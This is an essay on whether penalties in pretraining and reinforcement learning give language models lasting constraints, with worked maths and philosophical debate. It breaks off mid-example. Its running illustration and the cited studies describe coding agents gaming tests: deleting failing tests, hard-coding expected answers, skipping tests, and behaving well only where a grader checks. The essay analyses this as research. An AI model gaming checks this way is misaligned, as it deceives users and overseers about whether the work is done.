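# Whether Learning from Failures Gives Trained Models Internal Constraints

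## What counts as a constraint learned from failure

Machine-learning systems acquire most of their abilities through correction. A training program compares a model's output with some standard, measures how far it falls short, and adjusts the model to make similar outputs less likely. This happens when a language model predicts the wrong next word, a game-playing program loses, human raters reject a chatbot's answer, or an event that a forecasting model rated likely fails to happen. *Penalty* here means any signal that marks an output as wrong and triggers this adjustment. It is less clear whether penalties place lasting constraints on a model's knowledge and behavior or only make certain outputs rarer in the situations where the penalties were applied.

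A coding agent illustrates the difference. Its developers train the agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running software, to fix faulty programs. Each program comes with tests, short pieces of code that check whether it works correctly, and the agent earns a reward when all the tests pass. On one task, the agent fails to find the fault and deletes the test that keeps failing, so all the remaining tests pass. A grader, which may be a person or another program, notices the deletion and penalizes it, and after enough of these penalties the agent stops deleting tests.

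At least three lessons fit that history. The agent may have learned not to cheat, not to delete tests, or not to delete tests where a grader looks. All three produce the same behaviour in the training runs but different behaviour in other situations, so records of the training runs can't show which one the agent learned.

| Situation | Lesson: do not cheat | Lesson: do not delete tests | Lesson: do not delete tests where a grader looks |
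|---|---|---|---|
| A test fails and a grader checks for deletions | Leaves the test | Leaves the test | Leaves the test |
| A test fails and no grader checks | Leaves the test | Leaves the test | May delete it |
| The agent could switch the test off without deleting it | Leaves it on | May switch it off | May switch it off |
| A user asks the agent to remove an obsolete test | Removes it | Refuses | Refuses only if a grader looks |

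The agent is invented, but its behaviour is common. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a set of programming problems in which an agent can easily write the expected answers into its code or edit the test files. They saw explicit cheating by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *SpecBench* (2026) documents several strategies on 30 larger tasks, including one in which agents stored the visible tests in a lookup table instead of building the real software. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists subtler forms of cheating, including a case where an agent's written reasoning brought up a marker that can make the test system skip some of its tests. A penalty for deletion does not directly address any of these behaviours.

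It also matters which kinds of cheating the grader can detect. Gabor and colleagues used three detectors: extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The edit check would catch the deleted test but miss an answer written straight into the code, so training against that check alone would penalize the first kind of cheating and reward the second.

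### How training changes a model

A language model is a very large arithmetic function. It takes in text as numbers, transforms them through a long series of operations, and outputs a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in those operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and chooses among 50,257 tokens. It is the OpenAI model that the philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros use as their standard case in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024).

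Training needs a number to reduce, and that number is the *loss*. For a single next-token prediction the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* was 0.1 the loss is about 2.3; if *p* was 0.9 it is about 0.1. The training program then takes a *gradient step*:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is all the weights and L is the loss. The *gradient* ∇L gives the direction and size of the weight change that would raise the loss fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights in the opposite direction. The factor η keeps each step small.

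*Pretraining* repeats this step over an enormous body of text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes each update as making the correct token more probable in its context and the other tokens less probable. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further, on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples, to adapt it to a purpose.

*Reinforcement learning* differs in that the model first produces an output of its own and a score follows. Researchers then speak of the model as a *policy*, a rule π that gives each possible output or action *a* a probability in each situation *s*. One common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts by having people rank several answers to the same prompt according to stated norms such as truthfulness or harmlessness. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and its predictions serve as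 the reward. For the coding agent the score comes from running the tests and from the grader. In the simplest form of the method, one scored action changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, A \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where A is positive if the action did better than expected and negative if it did worse. A negative A pushes down the probability of deleting the test in that situation.

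Every situation shares the same weights, so the step also has effects elsewhere. For some other action *a′* in some other situation *s′*, a first-order approximation gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(a' \mid s') \approx \eta \, A \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(a' \mid s')$$

The product of the two gradients measures how far the two actions depend on the same weights in the same way. If deleting a test in one programming language and deleting a test in another run through much the same weights, a penalty for the first lowers the second as well. If switching a test off runs through different weights, its probability hardly moves. *Propagation* is the spread of a correction from the penalised cases to others that depend on the same point, and the formula shows why nobody can take it for granted. The overlap reflects how the model happens to compute its outputs, which need not match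 what depends on what in software. (The approximation covers one small step. Over thousands of steps the overlaps themselves change.)

The *training distribution* is the range of situations that appeared in training and how often each one appeared. Training improves the model's average performance over that range, so situations outside it add no penalty. Barandiaran and Almendros note that once a round of training ends, the weights stay fixed until somebody starts another.

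### Knowledge and conduct

A penalty can constrain a model's knowledge, by limiting what it represents as true, or its conduct, by limiting what it does. Here, a model represents a fact if some internal state carries information about the fact and the model's processing uses that information. The coding agent could acquire either constraint without the other.

Suppose the agent, when asked in a separate conversation, correctly says that deleting a failing test leaves the fault in the program, and can say which users the fault will affect. On a hard task it deletes the test anyway, because deletion still leads to the reward. Teaching this agent more about tests would not help, since its knowledge is already accurate. Some of the cheating in *The Verification Horizon* looks like this. An agent that shapes its repair around what the hidden tests are likely to contain presumably has some representation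 of the difference between satisfying the grader and fixing the software.

Suppose an agent never deletes tests because training has pushed the probability of the delete command close to zero. One of the user's colleagues has already removed the failing test by hand. When asked whether the program is ready for release, the agent runs the remaining tests, finds that they pass, and says yes. It has not learned that a missing test can leave a fault undetected. The grader would find nothing wrong with the agent's conduct, but anyone who relied on its answer would release a broken program.

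### Four criteria

An *internalised constraint* is a limit learned from failure that holds in new kinds of cases, under pressure, and after further training, and that affects the model's other reasoning.

A *held-out case* is a test case that developers keep out of training. It may still be of the kind that was penalised, such as another faulty program with another failing test. A new kind of case would be a test that the agent could weaken until it passes, or a set of accounts in which it could delete the one row that does not add up. To meet the criterion, the limit has to apply wherever the reason for the penalty applies, and only there. An agent that refuses to remove an obsolete test at its owner's request has applied the limit too broadly.

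Pressure is anything that makes the penalised output more advantageous or encourages it more strongly. For example, the task may have no honest solution, or the user may demand passing tests by any means or mention that nobody will check. This criterion differs from the one about new cases because pressure can be present even when the program and the test are entirely familiar.

It is harder to set a fair criterion for whether a constraint survives further training. Developers retrain their models often, and a constraint that vanished after unrelated fine-tuning on customer-service conversations would be worth little. But enough training in the opposite direction can remove any constraint stored in weights, because training can change those weights again. Constraints should therefore be compared by how much further training, and what kind, it takes to bring the behaviour back.

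An agent meets the criterion about other reasoning if the conclusions that ought to depend on the lesson do depend on it. An agent that has learned why deleting tests is wrong should flag a deleted test when it reviews someone else's code, and should be less confident that the program works. The agent that approved the release above fails this criterion.

Meeting one of the four criteria does not imply meeting the others. A model might learn only a reflex against the deleting command, which could withstand both pressure and retraining but have no effect on how the model reviews code or handles switched-off tests. A well-understood rule might shape code review and extend to new cases, yet fail the first time the model faces an impossible task. Each criterion can also be met to a greater or lesser degree, so anyone who claims that a model has "internalised" something should state which criteria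 it meets and how far.

In *suppression*, by contrast, a behaviour becomes less frequent but the capacity or tendency for it remains. Remaining capacity is weak evidence against a constraint, since an agent that inspects code for deleted tests must have some representation of how deleting tests can hide a failure. Stronger evidence is a remaining tendency, which shows when the behaviour returns after a change of setting, a stronger incentive or a modest amount of new training.

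### Whether anything is an error for the model

All of this assumes that the agent did something wrong, but one objection is that it cannot do anything wrong in the relevant sense. On this view, a model suffers no consequences from its errors, so they are errors only for the people who wanted a working program. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI made an informal version of this objection in a comment. The reader argued that a seasoned practitioner's hunch deserves trust because the practitioner has suffered the consequences of wrong ones, whereas a language model in mid-session has "nothing in the loop that bears a cost".

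Barandiaran and Almendros give the objection a philosophical basis, arguing that a language model is "not even directly affected" by its own activity and that it generates no norms or goals of its own. Their description of how a model works supports at least the first claim. No step of the processing they describe stores anything inside the model, and only the growing text carries over from one token to the next. An animal that eats a poisonous berry is physically changed by it, but if the coding agent deletes a test, its weights stay the same unless it is trained again.

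Other writers argue that what trained models lack is vulnerability. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) borrows the condition of *precariousness* from Birhane and McGann's account of language. An agent is precarious when its continuation is uncertain and has consequences for it. The paper holds that disembodied language agents participate in language but have neither a body nor precariousness. It also treats precariousness as something engineers could build into a system and inspect. If that is right, the lack of a stake is a feature of current designs and not of machines in general.

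Richard Sutton, who received the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a similar objection from engineering. "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse," he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview. Patel answered that next-token prediction is a goal, and that the model updates when its prediction fails. Sutton disagreed, because predicting a token changes nothing in the world, and because the token is what the model should say, not a prediction of how the world will respond. Yet he granted that in reinforcement learning the right thing to do is whatever brings reward, and that a model working on mathematics is in some way given the goal of finding a proof. His objection therefore applies to pretraining, but it doesn't seem to apply to the coding agent, at least during its reinforcement learning.

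Another version depends on social standing. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which speakers track what they and others have committed themselves to. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this picture to argue that people assess a model's outputs as part of their own scorekeeping, but the model keeps no score itself and so has no normative standing.

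Every version of the objection is appealing because the training procedure works the same way whichever behavior it reinforces. If the sign of A in the formula above were reversed, the same procedure would train the agent to delete tests, and nothing in the procedure would detect the error.

### The reply from selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the standard of error in a system's history. They draw on *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which the content of an internal state depends on its function, and its function depends on why selection or learning kept it. In the usual example, if a certain brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, then carrying that information is its function in living frogs, and it misfires when it responds to something else. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of neurons in the visual cortex that detect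 edges. When such a neuron fires with no edge present, it misrepresents the scene, and calling this an error doesn't require assuming that the neuron cares about it.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions. The internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. A language model's relations to the world are indirect, because they run through people who perceive the world and write about it. The paper accepts indirect relations, since most people who can think about enriched uranium have never been near any.

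The history condition is harder to meet. The 2023 version concedes that next-token prediction alone sets only a standard internal to language, which is whether the predicted token was right. Fine-tuning for truthfulness adds a standard that depends on the world, because the rewards depend at least partly on whether the answers match the facts. A false statement from the finished model then fails a standard that its own training established. This is true however often the model fails, just as prey animals' alarm states still represent predators even though the animals often raise false alarms.

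The dispute with Barandiaran and Almendros comes down, I think one may fairly put it, to what has to persist.

In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière state the general condition that selection kept a state because the information it carried helped the system persist or reproduce. When they apply this condition to chatbots, it is internal states that persist, surviving further training because they help produce accurate answers. Someone who ties error to a creature's own survival could object to this step, since the model as a whole had nothing to lose. The two philosophers also claim less than their critics sometimes suppose. They write that content of this kind does not entail a mind, understanding or consciousness, and their account of how a model can be wrong leaves open whether being wrong matters to it.

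The reply has a further gap when applied to the coding agent, because a training history can supply a standard of error that differs from the one the developers had in mind. Selection favours whatever earned the reward. If passing tests earned it, the surviving states carry information about what makes tests pass, and an agent that writes the expected answers into its code has not failed by that standard. If the agent was penalised only where a grader looked, the history fits all three lessons from the table equally well. The frog raises the same puzzle, because its ancestors would have prospered just as much by detecting small dark moving things.

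Critics who accept much of the framework make a version of this point. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs because raters reward what they take to be true. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) drops training history and derives functions from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. It gives the analogy of Roman concrete, whose minerals form structures that resist seawater. The builders didn't know about these structures, but on this account the minerals had the function of forming them because doing so served the builders' purpose. By the same reasoning, a coding agent deployed to fix software is malfunctioning when it deletes the failing test, whatever its training rewarded.

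Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that models fine-tuned for correctness may produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, but that these models still cannot make assertions because the people who interact with them cannot sanction them. Butlin and Viebahn evidently do not count a training penalty as a sanction.

### What the criteria can settle

Part of the objection can be tested. If a hunch deserves trust only because the person who has it bore the consequences of earlier mistakes, then systems that bear no consequences should learn shallow lessons that fail in new cases or under pressure. The four criteria test this prediction directly, and a model with nothing at stake whose constraint met all four would refute it.

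They also bear on the middle position in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), which holds that a system able to maintain a coherent set of norms, explain itself by them and react to corrections would go some way toward more grounded language. Coherence and response to correction are observable, and the criterion about other reasoning largely overlaps with them. Teleosemantics is also testable. Coelho Mollo and Millière say a good theory of content should help predict what happens when researchers intervene on an internal state. If some state in the coding agent represents that the fault remains, altering it should change both the agent's verdict on the release and its next action.

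An experiment could partly answer the question about human beliefs. Researchers could pick broken programs that reviewers reliably approve and see whether the agent's answers track the reviewers' approval or the programs' faults. The result alone would not settle what the agent's internal states are about, because that depends on which theory of content is correct.

Before running any such test, researchers have to define failure. They can define it by the developers' purpose without assuming that the model has purposes of its own.

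No score on the criteria could show that a model's error is an error for the model itself. *Asymmetric Communication* states that normative standing is something people confer within their practices, not a capacity that a system can have or lack, so a test of capacities cannot measure it. Barandiaran and Almendros could likewise accept a perfect score and still deny that the agent has norms of its own. A poor score would not prove them right either, because people have a great deal at stake in their mistakes and still break rules they understand when a deadline is close and nobody is checking.

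## What a next-word error changes during pretraining

Pretraining applies one kind of penalty, the loss −ln *p*, at every token of an enormous body of text. Nobody judges the model's predictions. The text itself supplies the standard. To see what such a penalty can teach, it helps to work through a single correction. (A token may be only a piece of a word, but the examples below treat each token as a whole word.)

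### The correction for one word

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. If the score of word *k* is *z*ₖ, a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let *y* be the word that actually came next. Then the loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient on a score is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises. The term −*z*ᵧ contributes −1 for the word that occurred and 0 for all the others. The logarithm contributes *p*ₖ for every word. So

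$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if word } k \text{ occurred} \\ p_k - 0 & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

Training moves against the gradient, which raises the score of the word that occurred in proportion to how far its probability fell short of 1, and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability.

In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model might give the last word a probability of 0.2 early in training and 0.99 later.

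| Next word | Early probability | Early gradient | Later probability | Later gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (occurred) | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.990 | −0.010 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.004 | +0.004 |
| a | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.004 | +0.004 |
| All other words together | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.002 | +0.002 |

The loss is 1.61 in the early case and 0.01 in the later one, where the push on Canberra's score is 80 times weaker. In the early case, most of the downward push is on Sydney's score because the model gave Sydney the highest probability. The score for "a" also falls, even though "The capital of Australia is a planned city" is true. The correction lowers the score of every word that did not occur, whether that word would have made the sentence false or just different.

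The scores depend on the weights, so the training program passes each score's gradient back to them:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\right)\nabla_\theta z_k$$

Here **1**[*k* = *y*] is 1 for the word that occurred and 0 otherwise. Whether the same step also raises the probability of Canberra after "Australia's parliament sits in" depends on how much the two computations overlap in the weights. Once the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.99, the training sentence produces the same tiny correction whether the model has memorised the phrase or learned some political geography.

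### Matching the frequencies in the text

Different words often follow the same context in the training text. If word *k* follows in a fraction *q*ₖ of cases and the model gives it probability *p*ₖ, the average gradient of the loss with respect to that word's score is *p*ₖ − *q*ₖ, which is zero only when the two are equal. The expected loss is lowest when they are equal for every word.

Suppose that 30% of otherwise identical contexts name Sydney as the capital and 70% name Canberra. When the model gives Sydney 0.3, each occurrence of Sydney pushes its score up by 0.7 and each occurrence of Canberra pushes it down by 0.3. Weighted by frequency, both pushes come to 0.21 and cancel. The falsehood keeps its 30%. A model that had somehow worked out the truth and gave Canberra 0.95 would do worse, with an average loss of 0.93 against 0.61 for the model that copies the frequencies. (Forecasters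 use the same property of the logarithm to score stated confidence.)

The pages may not be otherwise identical. If travel quizzes get Australia's capital wrong more often than encyclopaedias do, a model can lower its loss by learning which kind of page it is reading. It would then have some information about which sources tend to be right, but it would still write "Sydney" on a page that looked like a quiz.

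Real models use the same weights for every context, so they need not match frequencies exactly, and this sharing may favour the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. It measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to that solution and to every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would have a share of 50%. When the errors were random, the share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to one type of problem, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size, and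 Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to differences in length.

One exception to the pattern was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. It lost ground, leaving the correct solution with 55.6% in the largest of these models. Krestnikov had expected models to favour whatever compresses best, but two experiments meant to test that mechanism turned out to measure something else, so the reason for the preference is still unknown. These are small models on artificial problems, but the results fit the arithmetic above, in that pretraining can gradually reduce scattered mistakes but mostly leaves a falsehood that is about as regular as the truth.

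### When a low error rate rules anything out

Frequency matching concerns what the model should output in contexts that the training text covers. A constraint must also hold in cases outside the training set. Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which success on past examples guarantees success on new ones.

Suppose someone wants a rule for telling faulty programs from sound ones and writes down *N* candidate rules before looking at any data. They then collect *n* programs, drawn independently from one distribution, and keep a rule that makes no mistakes on them. How wrong could it still be? A rule that misjudges more than a fraction ε of programs from that distribution gets through all *n* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that any of the *N* candidates gets through while being that bad is therefore at most *N*e^(−εn). Setting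 this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that made no mistakes has a true error rate of at most ε. For *N* = 2²⁰ (about a million) rules, *n* = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is (13.86 + 3.00)/10,000, or about 0.17%. Errors constrain the outcome here because each example eliminates the rules that get it wrong, and a bad rule is very unlikely to get all 10,000 right by luck.

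The guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution. If a grader checked for deletions in every one of the coding agent's training cases, "do not delete tests" and "do not delete tests where a grader checks" both make no errors on those cases, and the bound applies equally to both. Failures in a setting without a grader would not contradict the theorem. More examples of the same kind would tighten the bound but would not solve this problem.

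For a large network, the bound is uninformative even on text like its training data. At 16 bits per weight, GPT-3's 175 billion weights have 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion possible settings, so ln *N* is about 1.9 trillion. The bound also requires independent examples, and neighbouring words in a document are not independent. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) therefore treats whole documents as the examples for this kind of bound, and notes that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. With a billion documents, the formula would limit GPT-3's error rate to about 190,000%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses the usual term for such a bound, *vacuous*. GPT-3 also makes many training errors, which calls for a different version of the bound, but the size of *N* causes the same problem there.

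Researchers can assign each possible model a weight *P*(*h*) in advance and replace ln *N* with ln(1/*P*(*h*)), so that a model with a short description gets a tighter bound. The improvement so far is modest. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtains a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 bits for uniform guessing over the vocabulary. This guarantees the right token a typical probability of about one in 29,000, against one in 50,000 for guessing. GPT-2 performs far better than that, so these guarantees do not explain its success.

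### Surviving tests and seeking them

Eliminating candidate rules through failed predictions resembles Karl Popper's account of science, in which theories gain standing by surviving tests that could have refuted them. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) examined how far the resemblance goes in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*. They focused on the *VC-dimension* of a set of hypotheses, which is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, however they are labelled, some hypothesis in the set matches the labels. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points under any labelling, but no arrangement of four points allows this, so their VC-dimension is three. If the VC-dimension is infinite, statistical learning theory gives no guarantee about future errors. This is close to Popper's complaint about theories that fit whatever happens.

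The number of weights in a language model does not by itself show that it could fit anything. Popper also treated a small number of adjustable parameters as a sign that a theory is easy to refute, but Corfield and colleagues give counterexamples. A family of sine-wave classifiers with a single parameter has infinite VC-dimension, and some classes with a great many parameters have a low one. Krestnikov's review of earlier work cites findings that neural networks can memorise random labels. These findings are more direct evidence that the networks can fit a wide range of data.

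The larger difference is where the tests come from. Corfield and colleagues consider the hypothesis that a flat plane can separate men from women by weight, height and waist. A statistical learner estimates future accuracy from whatever sample arrives. A Popperian who has found a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, and a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist, looks for a woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist. Finding her would refute the hypothesis, because the man lies midway on the straight line between the two women. Seldin and Schölkopf draw the same contrast between active falsification and passive learning from a stationary distribution in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*.

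Ordinary pretraining is passive in that developers choose the collection of text but do not select each document to expose a false rule the model currently relies on. A shortcut that agrees with the truth on nearly all the text can therefore go uncorrected, and someone has to construct cases where it fails.

### Good predictions without the law behind them

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built such cases with planets. They simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws, wrote each as a sequence of positions, and trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems not used in training, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position.

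Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of their distance. A model that had come to rely on these quantities should need few examples to learn to output the force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used *symbolic regression* to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, which did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that had access to the true masses, velocities and positions.

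Models trained on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares, gave a similar result. They almost always predicted legal moves, but when the researchers fine-tuned some of them to output the board, these models often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal next moves. A possible reason is that two boards with the same legal moves can call for the same prediction, in which case the error at that move can't teach the model to tell them apart. Errors at later moves might, but apparently they weren't enough to make the models keep track of the whole board.

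By the criteria in the previous section, the orbit model's knowledge holds in held-out cases of the kind it was trained on. That knowledge fails in a new kind of case that depends on the same physics, and the model does not use it consistently when reasoning about forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the training setup had obscured the physics. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model began training with no information about which places were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, then examined their models with *probes*, simple models trained on internal activations to read off what they encode. With 100 past positions as input, the probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, they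 recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999 (1 would be perfect).

So the model did learn something general, since the ellipse is a real regularity, which Kepler found before Newton explained it. But models given more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, so minimising the loss favoured the ellipse over the force. The force appeared most clearly when researchers who knew that two positions were enough gave the model only two. Probes show only that the force is present in the activations. The fine-tuning test of Vafa and colleagues measures whether such a model would use it in a new task.

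### Facts that the text rarely states

Unlike orbits, birthdays follow no pattern that a model could find, so a correction about one person's birthday cannot help it predict another's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining will lead a model to state falsehoods about such facts even if the training text contains no errors.

Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. It counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability, 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. If this classifier often errs, the model must often generate falsehoods:

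$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. On the right, err_class is the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid text and random falsehoods, |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ is the gap between the model's probability for statements above the threshold and their probability in real text. The classifier does badly on birthdays because nobody can infer an unseen date, and |*V*|/|*E*| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. The ordinary loss also keeps δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the loss, and training tends to find such improvements.

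Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often the model will err. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts correction terms, which for a billion examples come to about one percentage point plus δ.

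A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know", but that would conflict with fitting the training distribution. The loss measures how well the model's predictions match the text, and where the text nearly always follows "was born on" with a date, a model that predicted anything else would have a higher loss.

The result is narrower than the claim that language models must make things up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly or on systematic ones such as arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues add that the limit holds only for models whose probabilities still match the text in this way, and later training can change that. So during pretraining, how far a correction reaches depends on the subject. Correcting one sum can help with others because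 the same procedure covers them all, but corrections about birthdays have to succeed one at a time.

### Imitation and consequences

In his interview with Patel, Sutton also objects that text is the wrong standard for knowledge of the world, however well a model meets it. He describes knowledge as something a learner can check against what happens after it acts, whereas language models learn from a situation and a record of what a person did in it. He argues that they can therefore predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also argues that nothing can surprise them in the relevant sense, since an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change their weights.

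Patel's longer reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses a token and is rewarded according to how well it predicted the true one. The formulas partly support this description. The pretraining step raises ln *p* for the word that occurred, which is the reinforcement step with the advantage *A* fixed at 1. But in pretraining the writer of the text has already chosen the word, and the model gets no information about what would have followed from a choice of its own.

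Patel's stronger argument is that pretraining on human text gives later reinforcement learning a reasonable starting point. Models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through reinforcement learning, with checkable answers as the ground truth, and he argues that they could not have done so without that starting point. A model of what people say can therefore help a system learn what is true. He concedes much of the rest, including that deployed models do not keep learning and that current methods need extraordinary amounts of data.

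Another reply to Sutton's argument is that text contains many consequences. The log of a crashed program records what a computer did, and a laboratory report describes what happened when somebody heated a sample. A model that predicts the next word of such a result is predicting something about the world, although only through a written account of what followed another person's action. Sutton's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that pretraining teaches a model the effects of its own actions than against the claim that it teaches a model anything about effects.

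### What observation leaves open

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, makes this worry more formal, drawing on Popper and Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Barometer readings fall before storms, which could be because the reading causes the storm, the storm causes the reading, or low air pressure causes both. All three structures can produce the same observations, but forcing the needle down would make a storm more likely only in the first. In Pearl's notation, the observations determine *P*(storm | low reading) but not *P*(storm | do(low reading)), where "do" marks an intervention. Any method that uses only the observed distribution must give the same answer in all three cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Thomas, like Popper, holds that the missing information has to come from a conjecture that the data do not imply.

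The mathematics is standard, and a larger model or a lower loss does not get around it. However, Thomas claims the result only "absent additional causal assumptions". The planetary models of Liu and colleagues suggest that a helpful assumption may not need to contain much. They gave the model no information about gravity, only the assumption that the next position depends on the recent past. Their experiment tested for an internal trace of the force, not for answers about interventions, so it supports the reply only by analogy.

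Language offers another answer to Thomas's argument. Text about barometers includes records of readings and storms, but also explanations of air pressure and reports by people who have tampered with the instruments. If forcing the needle down caused storms, people would have written different things, so worlds with the same weather data can still differ in their text. How much a model gains from this depends on whether anyone has performed and described the relevant intervention. Thomas's argument still applies fully to questions that nobody has yet investigated.

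He also objects that training only selects among the functions an architecture can compute and never adds to them. The error bound holds only if that set of functions is fixed. But a fixed set can still be broad, and a model that can write arbitrary text can write a theory that its training data did not contain. It is harder to settle whether the model can recognise that the theory is good.

### Mistakes that the training text never shows

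When a model predicts the hundredth word of a proof during pretraining, the first 99 words come from the text, including any it would have got wrong. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*. It makes training fast because the program can compute the corrections for all the words in a passage at once. In use, the model continues from its own words. If it has only continued correct text, it has had no chance to learn that the previous line might be mistaken, and one error can spoil everything after it. A model that gets each word right with probability 0.99 and cannot recover from an error completes a 200-word derivation correctly only about 13% of the time.

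Liu and colleagues trained a model on exact planetary positions. When it then continued from its own predictions, small errors accumulated until the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the orbits much more stable, because the model had to predict well from slightly wrong inputs.

Language models have an advantage in learning to recover from errors, because human text is full of mistakes and corrections, such as forum users pointing out each other's errors. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI planted errors in chains of written reasoning and checked whether models could still reach the right answer. The ability appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens, showed some self-correction on all six of the study's tasks.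 Pretraining can therefore teach at least some recovery from errors.

But the model seldom uses this ability unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in only about 0.6% of a pretrained model's attempts at a set of mathematics problems, even though its internal states distinguished reflective passages from others. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reviews evidence that models have more trouble finding their errors than repairing them, and that their answers can get worse when they try to correct themselves without outside feedback. Other people's mistakes usually come with signs that something is wrong, such as a reply that begins "No", but a model's own mistakes lack these signs. They are also almost always plausible by the model's own estimate, since it gave them a high enough probability to write them. Training can penalise those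 mistakes only after the model produces them, as in reinforcement learning.

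## What a negative reward changes in a model

When a grader marks a model's own answer wrong, reinforcement learning lowers that answer's probability. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers become more likely. The grader doesn't identify a better answer, so which ones gain depends on the probabilities the model already gave them.

### One update on a wrong answer

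Suppose a model has to complete "17 × 6 =" and is choosing among four numbers. It picks 92, which is wrong, and receives a reward of −1. For simplicity, let training adjust the softmax scores directly. The reinforcement step from the first section then changes the score of each answer *k* by

$$\Delta z_k = \begin{cases} -\eta\,(1-p_k) & \text{if } k \text{ is the sampled answer} \\ +\eta\,p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

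With η = 1, which is far larger than a real step, the probabilities move like this:

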